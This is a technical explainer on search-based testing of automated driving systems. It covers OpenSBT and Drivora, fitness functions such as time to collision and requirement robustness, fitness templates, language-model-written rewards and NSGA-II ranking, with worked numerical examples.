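`Fitness` turns a trace into the fitness vector, and `Critical` is the test oracle. OpenSBT uses "critical" more narrowly than usual, since the class returns "true" only if a run breaks the user's rule. The tool needs this separate check because a Pareto front can contain passes, such as the run in which the car missed the pedestrian by 30 centimetres. The rule is easy to change, which makes results hard to compare between papers. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues count a run as a failure if the car is moving when it is within a metre of the pedestrian, so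 the 30-centimetre miss would be a failure under their rule.

`Optimizer` contains the search algorithm. Users can select one from pymoo, add a new one in pymoo's format, or write their own search loop. `ADASProblem` holds the scenario file, the names and bounds of the search variables, and the chosen simulator, fitness function and oracle.

OpenSBT therefore represents S, D, F and O, but has no class for the search objective. The algorithm and the user's choice of which results to keep determine the objective. The pedestrian example uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that searches for the Pareto front. OpenSBT saves every test it has run, so the user can also list all the failures found during the search, but NSGA-II does not optimise for spreading them over the failure region.

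Sorokin and colleagues set up the crossing twice to show that the components are interchangeable. The version in CARLA tests a braking system from fortiss, the Munich research institute that developed OpenSBT. The version in Prescan tests a Simulink braking system from a valet-parking project led by DENSO, and uses a different search algorithm, NSGAII-DT. It also needs a different scenario file, because Prescan has only limited support for OpenSCENARIO. Both versions use the same three search variables and two fitness functions.

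### One test through the loop

NSGA-II begins with a generation of tests spread over the search space. Suppose one of them is x = (1.5, 15, 25), the test from the earlier simulation walk-through, with the car at 15 m/s and 25 metres away.

Assume that the system starts to brake 0.9 seconds after the pedestrian sets off, and that it slows the car at 8 m/s². The car covers 13.5 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 11.5 metres. It reaches the pedestrian at

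√(15² − 2 × 8 × 11.5) = 6.4 m/s.

`Fitness` returns (0, 6.4) and `Critical` returns "true". Another test in the same generation has the same pedestrian and starting distance, but the car travels at 12 m/s. It stops 5.2 metres short, so its fitness values are (5.2, 0) and the run passes.

The collision dominates the pass, so the algorithm is more likely to build new tests from it, which it does by mixing values from good tests and changing them slightly. One new test might set the car's speed to 16 m/s, leading to a collision at 9.3 m/s and fitness values of (0, 9.3). This test dominates both earlier ones, and the next generation will probably contain even faster cars.

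With these assumptions, the car stops 15 centimetres short at 14 m/s, so the boundary between passing and failing lies just above that speed. An engineer might well want more tests around there to find out exactly when the system starts to fail. But the second objective rewards harder impacts, so it pulls the search away from the boundary.

The loop ends after a set number of generations or a set time. The published instructions show how to limit a search to two hours with 50 tests per generation. OpenSBT then writes all tests and their fitness values to a file, plots them for each pair of search variables, and can replay a run as a top-down animation.

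### Summarising failures with a decision tree

A list of several hundred failing tests is hard to interpret, so OpenSBT fits a decision tree to the results. The algorithm, known as CART (classification and regression trees), tries thresholds on each search variable and keeps the one that best separates failures from passes. The usual measure of separation is Gini impurity,

G = 2q(1 − q),

where q is the share of failures in a group. G is 0 if a group contains only failures or only passes, and 0.5 if it contains equal numbers of both.

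Suppose 40 of 100 tests failed, which gives an impurity of 0.48. A threshold on the car's speed divides the tests into two groups of 50, with 38 failures in the slower group and 2 in the faster one. The average impurity falls to 0.22. The algorithm then looks for the best threshold within each group and continues until the groups are nearly pure or too small to divide. Each final group corresponds to a box in the search space, such as "car slower than 8 m/s and starting distance under 20 metres".

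For the CARLA example, Sorokin and colleagues give one condition for failure, an ego vehicle speed below 8.33 m/s (30 km/h). This result is surprising, because a slow car is easier to stop, and they do not explain it. The braking system may have a weakness at low speed, or the scenario may be laid out so that a fast car passes the crossing point before the pedestrian gets there. The decision tree is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the animated runs might be.

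The boxes are also only predictions. In the example with 100 tests, the box of slower cars contains 12 passes, and it may include areas where the search ran no tests. An engineer can check a box by running new tests spread evenly across it.

Sorokin and colleagues suggest using the conditions to debug the system or define its operational design domain. A condition such as "fails above 80 km/h" could become a speed limit for the system. The published condition would be much harder to use this way, because a car has to pass through low speeds every time it sets off.

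### How well tested is the tool?

The evaluation in the OpenSBT paper consists of the two usage examples and feedback from DENSO. DENSO engineers used the tool to compare several evolutionary algorithms on an emergency-braking system and reported that it made the comparison easier. Two of the paper's five authors work for DENSO, so the feedback is not independent. On the fortiss website, Sorokin and colleagues describe OpenSBT as "evaluated by" DENSO, which overstates positive feedback that included no measurements.

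The two examples show that OpenSBT's components work together with two simulators and two algorithms. The paper does not compare the number of failures found with a random baseline. The algorithm and fitness function that the user chooses would mainly determine whether a search finds more failures than random testing. The paper also does not measure how much time the tool saves. Sorokin and colleagues planned to measure this in a study where computer science students, in groups of four or five, would build and modify a testing pipeline either with OpenSBT or from scratch.

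### Later versions and uses

The OpenSBT documentation, which had reached version 0.1.7 by March 2026, describes adapters for CARLA and Prescan, and a tutorial uses esmini, a lightweight simulator, to test a lane-keeping system. Beginners can start with a built-in dummy simulator that moves a car and a pedestrian in straight lines and needs no graphics card. The example search varies the direction and speed of both over 50 generations of 20 tests. This is a quick way to learn the software, but any collisions it finds are not evidence of how a real driving system would behave.

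Sorokin and colleagues list a replication of earlier work among OpenSBT's applications. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) reports such a replication, in which researchers tried NSGAII-DT on a different industrial driver-assistance system from the original study's. Researchers have also used OpenSBT as a base for new methods. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) adds camera-image distortions to the search variables, so that the algorithm can look for dangerous combinations of traffic and poor images.

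*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) extends OpenSBT to run each test in several simulators and merge the results. Even with the software interface, the researchers needed considerable effort to find hardware that suited all the simulators, partly because BeamNG runs on Windows but not Linux and was at first very slow on one of their graphics cards.

SimFusion changes only the step that runs the tests. Before each run, a learned classifier estimates whether a fast, simplified simulator would give the same verdict as a detailed one. If agreement seems likely, the test runs in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. In the braking scenario, this raised the average number of failures found in three hours from 76 to 247, counting only failures the detailed simulator confirmed.

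All the methods in this comparison used the same search algorithm, fitness functions and oracle, so the difference must come from how each method evaluated its tests. The classifier seems to account for only part of the gain. When Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues replaced it with a random choice between the two simulators, the full method found 17% more failures than the random version for this driving system. Collecting the classifier's training data took 7.4 hours, which is worthwhile only if testers reuse the classifier over several searches.

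### The scenario still comes first

OpenSBT needs a parameterised scenario, so searching with it requires the same preparation as scenario-based testing. Sorokin and colleagues leave this preparation outside the tool, and they call the choice of variables and bounds crucial.

In the pedestrian example, the pedestrian moves at up to 3 m/s, but a running child can be faster. If the system failed only with pedestrians moving at 4 m/s or more, the search would never find the fault, however long it ran. The upper limit on starting distance excludes other tests in the same way. Within the ranges, the search spares the engineer from guessing which combinations are dangerous.

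### Drivora's waypoints and timings

Drivora, the tool from Cheng and colleagues, works with much less structure. Its scenario template contains the type, route and start time of each vehicle and pedestrian, the positions of obstacles, the weather, and the lengths of traffic-light phases. Routes can be lists of waypoints, positions a vehicle passes in order. The template is called OpenScenario but is separate from ASAM's OpenSCENARIO languages.

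In this template, a cut-in occurs if another car's waypoints lead it into the ego vehicle's lane at the right moment. Because the template does not represent cut-ins explicitly, the engineer does not have to name the manoeuvre in advance, and the search may find a manoeuvre that nobody had considered.

Describing other cars' paths with waypoints makes the search space much larger. Four cars with ten waypoints each need 80 coordinates, before counting start times, weather or traffic lights. Many changes to these numbers will produce cars that never come near the ego vehicle, or that move as no driver would. The results are also harder to summarise. An engineer can use a finding such as "fails below 30 km/h", but can learn very little from a threshold on the east–west position of a car's seventh waypoint.

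Drivora's seed scenarios set the ego vehicle's route and the part of the map used. A script can generate them, for example ten routes of 50 to 200 metres in one of CARLA's towns. The search then varies what happens around the vehicle on the route the user has chosen.

Most of the twelve driving systems that come with Drivora are research models. According to the tool's instructions, nine are end-to-end networks, two are vision-language models, and only one, Pylot, is modular. Apollo is not included. Of the five testing methods, two are random samplers, one of them for tests with several ego vehicles. The other three are AV-Fuzzer, BehAVExplor and SAMOTA. SAMOTA uses learned surrogate models to run fewer simulations. Cheng and colleagues describe their versions as prototypes that may differ from the originals, so a weak result for AV-Fuzzer in Drivora would not necessarily mean the published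 method is weak.

So far, the evidence for Drivora comes from demonstrations. In one, three cars controlled by the same driving system blocked each other and none could continue, a failure that cannot occur when only one car runs the software. Cheng and colleagues also found that the rate of completed tests grew almost in proportion to the number of parallel simulators. They had not yet compared the five methods systematically across the twelve systems, and they left reinforcement learning for a later version.

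## Fitness functions: how a search measures closeness to failure

In the pedestrian crossing scenario, the fitness values were distance and speed. OpenSBT includes a ready-made function for time to collision, but Sorokin and colleagues expect users to define the fitness function for each scenario. The choice matters because the algorithm improves whatever number it receives, even if a better number does not mean a more dangerous test.

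### Fitness, verdict, risk and coverage

Risk indicators and coverage measures are easy to confuse with the oracle's verdict and the fitness value. A risk indicator, or criticality metric, estimates how dangerous a situation is. Traffic engineers also use risk indicators on real roads, outside any search for failures. A coverage measure describes a whole set of tests, for example by counting the kinds of road it includes.

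One quantity can serve several of these purposes. For a lane-keeping system, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* uses the car's largest distance from the lane centre as the fitness value, and counts the run as a failure if it exceeds a threshold. Coverage needs a separate measure, a map that sorts the tests by the road's curvature and number of turns. In one example, 412 tests filled 48 cells of the map, and 13 of those cells contained a failure. A test on a new kind of road fills another cell even if the car stays exactly in the middle of its lane, which is the worst possible fitness value for the search.

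*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) records a criticality score for later analysis but guides its search with simpler signals. A language model writes the movements of the cars around the ego vehicle, and a collision counts as a failure. The tool computes each run's criticality score from the time to collision, the smallest distance, the shortfall against a safety distance and the time that passed before the crash. The search uses how many of the last ten tests ended in a collision and how soon the collisions happened. When these signals stop improving, a stronger model writes new instructions for the first one.

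Some tools build coverage into the fitness function. EVITA, the tool in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), tests several automated vehicles together. It counts the time steps in which the vehicles interact, and favours scenarios that differ from earlier ones and use few vehicles. Such a search should produce a wide range of encounters, but it isn't guided from near misses towards collisions, because none of these values measures how close a scenario came to a crash.

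### The common measures on one trace

Suppose a car travelling at 8 m/s has just cut in 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which is travelling at 16 m/s. After one second, the ego vehicle starts to brake at 4 m/s² and drifts slightly within its lane. The last column of the trace uses a simple safety distance, the distance the ego vehicle covers in half a second.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Ego speed (m/s) | Closing speed (m/s) | Time to collision (s) | Distance from lane centre (m) | Gap minus safety distance (m) |
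|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 2.50 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 1.50 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 14 | 6 | 1.42 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3.0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | none | 0.5 | 0 |

A fitness function reduces each column to one number. Below, d is the gap, v the ego vehicle's speed, u the other car's speed and y the distance from the lane centre.

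| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | min d(t) | 4 m, at 3.0 s |
| Minimum time to collision | min d(t) / (v(t) − u(t)), while v > u | 1.42 s, at 1.5 s |
| Speed at the closest point | v(t*), where d(t*) is the minimum distance | 8 m/s, at 3.0 s |
| Largest distance from the lane centre | max \|y(t)\| | 0.6 m, at 2.5 s |
| Smallest safety margin | min (d(t) − d_safe(t)) | −0.5 m, at 2.5 s |

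The most dangerous moment of the run depends on the measure. The gap is smallest at the end, when the cars are travelling at the same speed and the danger has passed. Time to collision is lowest halfway through, while the ego vehicle is still closing in. The speed at the closest point suggests a serious event, but the closing speed there is zero. OpenSBT's use of speed at the closest point makes sense for a pedestrian, who hardly moves along the road, but closing speed is more informative for two moving cars.

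Some measures fail in certain situations. *Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (2022) points out that distance is unreliable for two vehicles driving side by side, which are close but in no danger. Time to collision works only when one vehicle follows another, and gives unusable results at intersections. It is also undefined when the gap is constant or growing, so the tool has to substitute a value.

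Using the average distance instead of the minimum can reverse the ranking of two runs. *SafePlanner* (2026), which tests the planning part of a driving system, includes the average distance to the other vehicle in its fitness score. The average gap in the trace is 10.1 metres. A run in which the ego vehicle followed the other car at a steady 10 metres and the same speed would have a slightly lower average, so it would count as more dangerous than the trace.

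### Robustness of a requirement

A tool can also derive the fitness function from a written requirement. The engineer states the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, give the example of a car that must stay below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds:

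G[0,20] (Speed < 120)

Robustness measures how far a trace is from breaking the requirement. Here it is the smallest value of 120 − Speed during those 20 seconds. A top speed of 113 mph gives a robustness of 7, and a top speed of 124 mph gives −4. A negative value means the run broke the requirement, so the same number can be used to rank runs and to identify the ones that failed.

The robustness of a longer requirement is calculated from the values of its parts. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, "A or B" takes the higher, and "not A" changes the sign. "If A, then B" is therefore max(−A, B). The smallest safety margin in the cut-in is the robustness of "the gap always exceeds the safety distance". Its value of −0.5 shows that the run broke this requirement without a collision.

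The rules compare numbers without regard to their units. One requirement that Formica and colleagues tested is that a car must stay below 35 mph for four seconds if its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds. If the engine reaches 3,500 rpm, the condition does not apply and the run passes with a robustness of at least 500. If the engine peaks at 2,990 rpm and the car at 30 mph, the robustness is max(−10, 5) = 5. The search therefore has to lower the engine speed a long way before the car's speed affects the result. Scaling each signal to its own range reduces the difference in scale, but someone has to choose the ranges.

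### Templates for getting the right scene

A small safety margin is useful only if the run contains the situation the engineer wanted to test. *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019) describes a motorway example with ten parameters. The ego vehicle catches up with a slow car and moves into the middle lane behind a leading car. A third car is supposed to move into the same lane at the same time, behind the ego vehicle. The parameters set where and when the three other cars start, how fast they drive, and when the third car changes lanes.

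Most combinations of these values do not produce the scene. The ego vehicle may stay in its lane or pull in ahead of the leading car, or the third car may move over several seconds late. Narrowing the ranges cannot prevent this, because the driving system decides when the ego vehicle changes lanes. Hauer and colleagues therefore put the conditions into the fitness function, using one template for each type of condition.

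The fitness function template for safety is the smallest safety margin, min(d(t) − d_safe(t)). Hauer and colleagues take the safety distance, d_safe(t), from a safe operating envelope, which models the space the vehicle must keep around itself at each moment. They define a good test as one that brings a correct system close to the edge of this envelope and makes a faulty one cross it.

The position template measures how far a vehicle is from where it should be at a given moment. If the ego vehicle should be behind the leading car when it changes lanes, the value is

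s_ego − s_lead, if the ego vehicle is ahead, and 0 otherwise,

where s is the position along the road. (The general version in the paper has the condition the wrong way round, but the worked example is correct.) If the ego vehicle should be between two cars, the value is its distance from the midpoint between them, or 0 once it is in the gap.

The timing template does the same for events. Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes between 8 and 12 seconds, and the third car may start to move over up to one second earlier. The permitted window runs from 7 to 12 seconds, and its midpoint is 9.5. A start at 15 seconds gives a value of 5.5, a start at 13 seconds gives 3.5, and a start at 11 seconds, which is inside the window, gives 0.

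These values cannot simply replace one another. A run with the wrong timing might score 5.5, while a correct but harmless run has a safety margin of 12 metres. The search minimises the fitness value, so it would rank the wrong scene first. Hauer and colleagues solve this by nesting the templates and adding a large offset at every level except the innermost. With powers of ten as offsets, the ranking might look like this:

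| Run | Fitness |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle never changes lanes | ∞ |
| It pulls in 40 m ahead of the leading car | 100,040 |
| It pulls in 15 m ahead of the leading car | 100,015 |
| The order is right, but the timing is off by 5.5 s | 1,005.5 |
| Correct scene, smallest safety margin 12 m | 12 |
| Correct scene, safety distance violated by 3 m | −3 |

A test of the intended form always scores better than any other if each offset is larger than any value the next level can produce. Within each level, the function still ranks tests by how close they are to the intended scene. If every wrong scene received the same penalty, the algorithm would "perform like random selection", according to Hauer and colleagues. They use a constant penalty only for runs without a lane change, because many tests in their ranges contain a lane change.

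Tools that optimise several objectives can keep the templates separate. The algorithm improves the positions and timing at the same time, and the safety value stays at infinity until both are right.

Hauer and colleagues used the templates to write fitness functions for all 24 types of motorway collision and near-collision in an analysis of a large study of everyday driving. They did not compare these functions with ones written from scratch, so the paper does not show how many more failures the templates help find. They also treat the system as safe if the worst test has a safety margin of at least zero. This is valid only if the search has found the true worst case, which evolutionary algorithms and similar methods cannot guarantee.

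Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner (2021), in *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, transfer the templates to intersection scenarios such as left turns and advise on avoiding mistakes. On a straight motorway, the distance along the road shows which car is ahead. A car turning left and an oncoming car cannot be compared this way, but their paths cross, so a fitness function can compare when they reach the crossing area.

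Suppose the ego vehicle reaches this area after 6 seconds, and the engineer wants the oncoming car to arrive within one second of it. An arrival at 10 seconds would score 4 plus the offset, and one at 8 seconds would score 2 plus the offset. The safety margin would count only for arrivals between 5 and 7 seconds.

### Fitness functions that mislead

The simplest poor choice of fitness function is the verdict itself, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. All passes then score the same, so the search can only guess until it finds a failure. If one test in a thousand fails, a search that runs 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of finding no failures. Minimum distance distinguishes between passes, but it is 0 for every collision, so it cannot separate a light touch from an impact at 15 m/s. This is one reason OpenSBT's example adds the car's speed.

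Even a graded measure may not guide the search toward a failure. Suppose the car fails to stop for a pedestrian only when the sun is at one angle to the camera. At every other angle it stops the same distance from the pedestrian, so the fitness value does not change as the search approaches that angle.

Minimum distance takes no account of whether the pedestrian is in front of the car or behind it. For example, a car 4.5 metres long is travelling at 15 m/s and is 12 metres from the crossing point when a pedestrian 2 metres from its path starts to cross at 1.5 m/s. The rear of the car passes the crossing point after 1.1 seconds, when the pedestrian has walked 1.65 metres, so the pedestrian crosses safely behind it. OpenSBT's two functions return a distance of 0.35 metres and a speed of 15 m/s. This run therefore dominates the one in which the car braked and stopped 5.2 metres short, even though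 the car did not need to brake here.

The search may then try a faster pedestrian. At 2 m/s, the pedestrian reaches the car's path after one second and walks into its side. The distance is 0 and the car is moving, so the oracle reports a failure. The engineer can exclude such runs by adding a timing condition, which requires the pedestrian to enter the path before the front of the car arrives. In the original run, the front arrived after 0.8 seconds and the pedestrian after 1.33 seconds, so the value for this condition would be 0.53 plus the offset.

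If the ego vehicle stands still 25 metres from the crossing, its fitness values are a distance of 25 metres and a speed of 0 m/s. The search treats this as a very safe run and moves away from the conditions that produced it, even if the car stopped because it misread a sign. An engineer could also require the car to cover 50 metres within 30 seconds. The stationary car falls 50 metres short, so the robustness of the two requirements together is min(25, −50) = −50, a clear failure. But a collision scores 0 on distance, so the search ranks a stationary car as far worse than a crash and may concentrate on such runs. Keeping progress and distance as separate objectives, or running two searches, avoids this.

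**Two objectives in one sum.** Suppose an engineer combines distance and speed as

f = w × distance − speed

and the search minimises f. With w = 1, a collision at 6 m/s scores −6. A car that passes 10 metres from the pedestrian at 22 m/s scores −12, so the search prefers the harmless pass and simply makes the car go faster. Dividing each quantity by the top of its range, 60 metres and 22 m/s, does not help. The collision then scores −0.27 and the pass −0.83.

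With a weight of 100 on distance, the collision ranks first, but a centimetre of distance then counts as much as 1 m/s of speed. *SafePlanner* uses a weighted sum of distance, position in the lane and heading, and the criticality score in *Teach-to-Crash* also has fixed weights. Nesting makes the order of priorities explicit. Pareto sorting, which many evolutionary algorithms use, needs no weights because it keeps both tests.

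### Requirements and engineers' knowledge

Robustness takes no account of how a system works, only of what it must not do. An engineer may know more. To make a car exceed 120 mph, it obviously helps to press the throttle and leave the brake alone. Formica and colleagues write this as a manual fitness function, the average brake input minus the average throttle input. Their tool, ATheNA, combines such a function with the robustness of the requirement:

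f = p × f_automatic + (1 − p) × f_manual

The tool uses only robustness when p = 1 and only the engineer's function when p = 0. A search stops when the robustness falls below zero, so the engineer's function affects which tests the tool runs but not what counts as a failure.

Formica and colleagues tested ATheNA on seven models from ARCH, an international competition for testing tools. The models simulate an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a levitating magnet, a wind turbine, a line of five cars, an F-16 fighter's collision avoidance and a steam condenser. None is an automated driving system in traffic. The models had 27 requirements, which the researchers combined with different input ranges to make 39 problems. For each problem and each value of p, they ran 50 searches of up to 300 simulations. Some of the results, as the share of searches that found a failure:

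| Requirement | Manual only | Equal mix | Automatic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth gear stays engaged for 2.5 s | 62% | 50% | 4% |
| Below 35 mph for 4 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 40% | 96% | 100% |
| All five cars keep their distance for 50 s | 42% | 80% | 62% |
| All 39 problems | 57% | 65% | 57% |

Neither kind of function is better overall, but their results differ greatly on individual requirements. Robustness probably gives the search little guidance on the gear requirement, because a car is either in fourth gear or not. The equal mix beat the automatic functions by an average of 7.9 percentage points and the manual ones by 8.1. On one problem, only mixtures found any failures. But on 10 of the 39 problems, the equal mix did worse than the better of the two functions alone, by as much as 24 points.

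With the best value of p for each problem, the gains rose to 11.9 and 12.1 points. Formica and colleagues chose these values using the same searches that produced the reported gains, so a tester who had to choose p in advance should expect smaller gains.

The researchers spent about five hours studying each model and then about five minutes writing each manual function. They also gave six of the problems to two undergraduates, who had only a short description of each model and needed about six minutes per function. For five of the six problems, a single search of up to 1,500 simulations found a failure using at least one student's function. This is encouraging, but two students are a very small sample, and traffic scenarios involve more conditions than throttle and brake settings.

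### Functions written by language models

More recent work uses a language model instead of an engineer to write the function. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AED*, used GPT-4o, now an old model, to write reward functions for cars that learn to cause accidents. A reward plays much the same role as a fitness value, but it guides an agent that acts during the run. The model wrote six functions for each type of accident, and a person watched the results and picked the best function. The tests ran in a simple motorway and roundabout simulator.

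Qiu and colleagues then added a learned function. They trained a model on pairs of runs, one with the intended accident and one without, so that the intended run would receive the higher total reward R. The training treats the probability that run A is the intended one as

P = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

A difference of 2 between the totals gives a probability of 88%. The final system combines this learned function with the one the language model wrote.

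The results below are the share of runs with the intended accident for which the tested system was responsible. VI (value iteration) is a planner and D3QN is a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning.

| Setting | Hand-written reward | Language model's reward | With learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, left lane change, VI, two adversaries | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Motorway, left lane change, D3QN, three adversaries | 58% | 32% | 89% |
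| Roundabout, rear-end, VI, three adversaries | 11% | 6% | 18% |
| Roundabout, rear-end, RVI (a robust version of VI), two adversaries | 14% | 3% | 3% |

The full system beat the hand-written reward in all 18 motorway settings. In the roundabout, it did better in 13 settings, worse in four and equally badly in one. But the comparison favours the language model, because each of its functions targeted one type of accident, while a single hand-written reward covered all three. In the first setting, the hand-written reward also caused right-lane-change accidents in 40% of runs and rear-end accidents in 2%, so it led to one of the three types in about 76%. Much of the gap between 34% and 97% therefore comes from targeting a particular accident. The evidence for the learned function is stronger, because Qiu and colleagues measured the same system with and without it.

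*LD-Scene* (2025) also uses GPT-4o, to write a function that steers a generator of traffic movements towards a collision between a chosen car and the ego vehicle. GPT-4o sets the function's weights too, from a higher range if the user asks for an "aggressive" manoeuvre than for a "gentle" one. The chosen car hit the ego vehicle in 40.75% of scenarios, compared with 24.72% and 22.69% for two earlier methods. Without any such function, the same generator produced collisions in 1.26% of scenarios. The function has a strong effect, but the earlier methods also used different generators, and nobody tried a hand-written function in *LD-Scene*'s generator. The chosen car also hit other traffic in 4.93% of scenarios, against less than 1% for the earlier methods.

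A language model can also judge how dangerous a finished scenario is. *From Words to Collisions* (2025) uses models' comments to guide changes to the scenario. The researchers tried several prompts before producing one of the examples, a modified scene in Antwerp.

*Teach-to-Crash* relies even less on a detailed fitness function, since its language models receive only rough feedback on recent tests. On average, 90.8% of its tests ended in a collision, compared with 79.1% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm whose fitness function supplies the criticality score in *Teach-to-Crash*. PAFOT still found more collisions per simulated hour (179 against 136), though its results varied more. Ghazal and colleagues changed both how tests are written and the feedback, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

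On the ARCH problems, a language model can sometimes find a failure without a fitness value. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the model proposed the inputs and ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements against the best tools from the 2025 competition. For six of them, it found a failure in the first simulation of every search, before it had any results to learn from. Where the signals had a clear meaning, it could reason about cause and effect, much as ATheNA's users did when they chose more throttle and less brake.

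## Evolutionary search: from a population of tests to failures

A fitness function can only rank tests that have already run, so most search-based tools use an evolutionary algorithm to propose new ones. The algorithm keeps a group of tests, called the population, builds new tests from the better ones and drops the worst. Genetic algorithms are the most common type.

### One generation, step by step

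**Encoding.** The algorithm needs each test in a form it can take apart and recombine. For the pedestrian crossing, a list of three numbers is enough: the pedestrian's speed, the car's speed and the starting distance.

In their experiments with SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues started the emergency-braking search with an initial population of 20 tests, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each parameter's range into 20 equal slices and takes one value from each. Twenty random values would leave about a third of the slices empty.

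**Simulation.** The tool runs all 20 tests and computes their fitness values. At 30 seconds per test, this takes ten minutes.

**Selection.** To choose a parent, the algorithm draws two tests at random and takes the better one. In a population of 20, this gives the best test a 10% chance of being chosen each time, compared with 5% if parents were picked purely at random. Weaker tests can still be chosen, which keeps the population varied.

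**Crossover.** Two parents produce two children. With simulated binary crossover, a common method for numerical values, parents with values p₁ and p₂ have children with values

c₁ = ½[(1 + β)p₁ + (1 − β)p₂] and c₂ = ½[(1 − β)p₁ + (1 + β)p₂],

where β is a random number, usually close to 1. If β is 1, the children copy their parents. A smaller β moves the children's values closer together, and a larger one moves them further apart. The example below uses β = 1 for the pedestrian's speed, 1.2 for the car's speed and 0.8 for the starting distance. As before, the car starts to brake after 0.9 seconds and slows at 8 m/s².

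| Test | Pedestrian's speed (m/s) | Car's speed (m/s) | Starting distance (m) | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 1.5 | 15 | 25 | 6.4 |
| Parent 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Child 1 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 23.7 | 9.2 |
| Child 2 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 |

In one child test, the vehicle hits the pedestrian harder than in either parent test, and in the other it hits more gently. Crossover doesn't take braking into account, so the search improves its tests by producing many children and keeping the good ones.

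**Mutation.** The algorithm then changes some of the children's values, usually by a small amount. It commonly changes each of n variables with probability 1/n, so with three variables about 30% of children stay unchanged. Without mutation, a population in which every pedestrian walked at 1.5 m/s could never produce a faster pedestrian.

The algorithm selects the 20 tests of the next generation from the 20 parents and 20 children. A failing test that isn't selected still appears in the final results, because OpenSBT saves every test.

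The search usually stops when its time runs out, whether or not it is still finding new failures. The SimFusion experiments ran an average of 360 braking tests, or 18 generations, in three hours in the detailed simulator. For FrenetiX, a motion planner tested on a simulated motorway, six hours allowed only 70 tests, or seven generations of ten. That gives selection very little opportunity to improve the tests, especially with ten search variables.

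### How NSGA-II ranks tests

Selection and survival both need to know which test is better, and with two objectives there is often no clear answer. NSGA-II, short for non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II, solves this by sorting the tests into fronts. Take five pedestrian tests, with distance to be minimised and speed to be maximised:

| Test | Minimum distance (m) | Speed at that moment (m/s) | Front |
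|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 3 |

B dominates A because the car hit the pedestrian in both tests but was going faster in B. C dominates D because the car came closer to the pedestrian at the same speed. No test dominates B or C, so they form the first front. The algorithm sets them aside and repeats the comparison with the other three. A is better than D on distance and worse on speed, so neither dominates the other, but both dominate E. A and D therefore form the second front, and E forms the third.

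C is in the first rank although the car missed the pedestrian by a metre, while A, a real collision, is in the second. This is correct for Pareto optimisation, and C may be a useful parent, since the car could hit the pedestrian at 12 m/s if the pedestrian arrived slightly earlier. But a tester looking for failures would want to keep A. If the next generation had room for three tests, B and C would take two places, and A would have to compete for the third with D, in which the car missed by three metres.

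When only part of a front fits in the next population, NSGA-II keeps the tests in its less crowded parts. For each objective, the algorithm divides the gap between a test's two neighbours by the range of the whole front. The sum of these values is the test's crowding distance. Tests at the ends of the front get an infinite distance, so the algorithm keeps them first.

Suppose the first front also contained F (0.1, 9.5) and G (0.6, 11), and there were three places. B and C are the ends and stay. F lies between B and G, and G lies between F and C, so their crowding distances are

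F: (0.6 − 0)/1 + (11 − 9)/3 = 1.27
G: (1 − 0.1)/1 + (12 − 9.5)/3 = 1.73

G gets the last remaining place because F is very close to B. When a front has only two tests, as in {A, D}, both are endpoints and crowding distance cannot rank one above the other, so the search chooses at random between the collision and the three-metre miss.

To avoid this, *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin and Kerscher, 2024) changes the survival rule to put failing tests first and only then compare fronts and crowding distances. The order for the five tests becomes B, A, C, D, E, and both collisions survive. Crowding distance measures variety only in the fitness values, so it does not indicate whether the search reaches the whole failure region.

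### One target per requirement

A complete driving system has more than two requirements. *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) tested Pylot, a modular driving system, against six requirements: following the centre of the lane, obeying traffic rules, reaching its destination in time, and avoiding collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects.

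Pareto sorting gives little guidance with so many objectives. If the values were independent, the chance that one test dominates another would be 1/4 with two objectives and 1/64 with six, so most tests would end up in the first front. The sorting would also favor compromises, such as a run that comes moderately close to breaking all six requirements but breaks none.

Many-objective search treats each requirement as a separate objective. MOSA, an algorithm first used to cover the branches of ordinary program code, keeps a list of requirements that no test has yet broken. If the car hits a pedestrian in a test, MOSA saves that test in an archive and removes pedestrian collisions from the list. It then selects as parents the tests that come closest to breaking one of the remaining requirements. The search produces a small set of tests, ideally including a failure for every requirement.

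This keeps the search from spending all its time on the easiest failure. But it largely stops looking for a kind of failure once it has found one example, so it may miss a second fault that also leads to pedestrian collisions.

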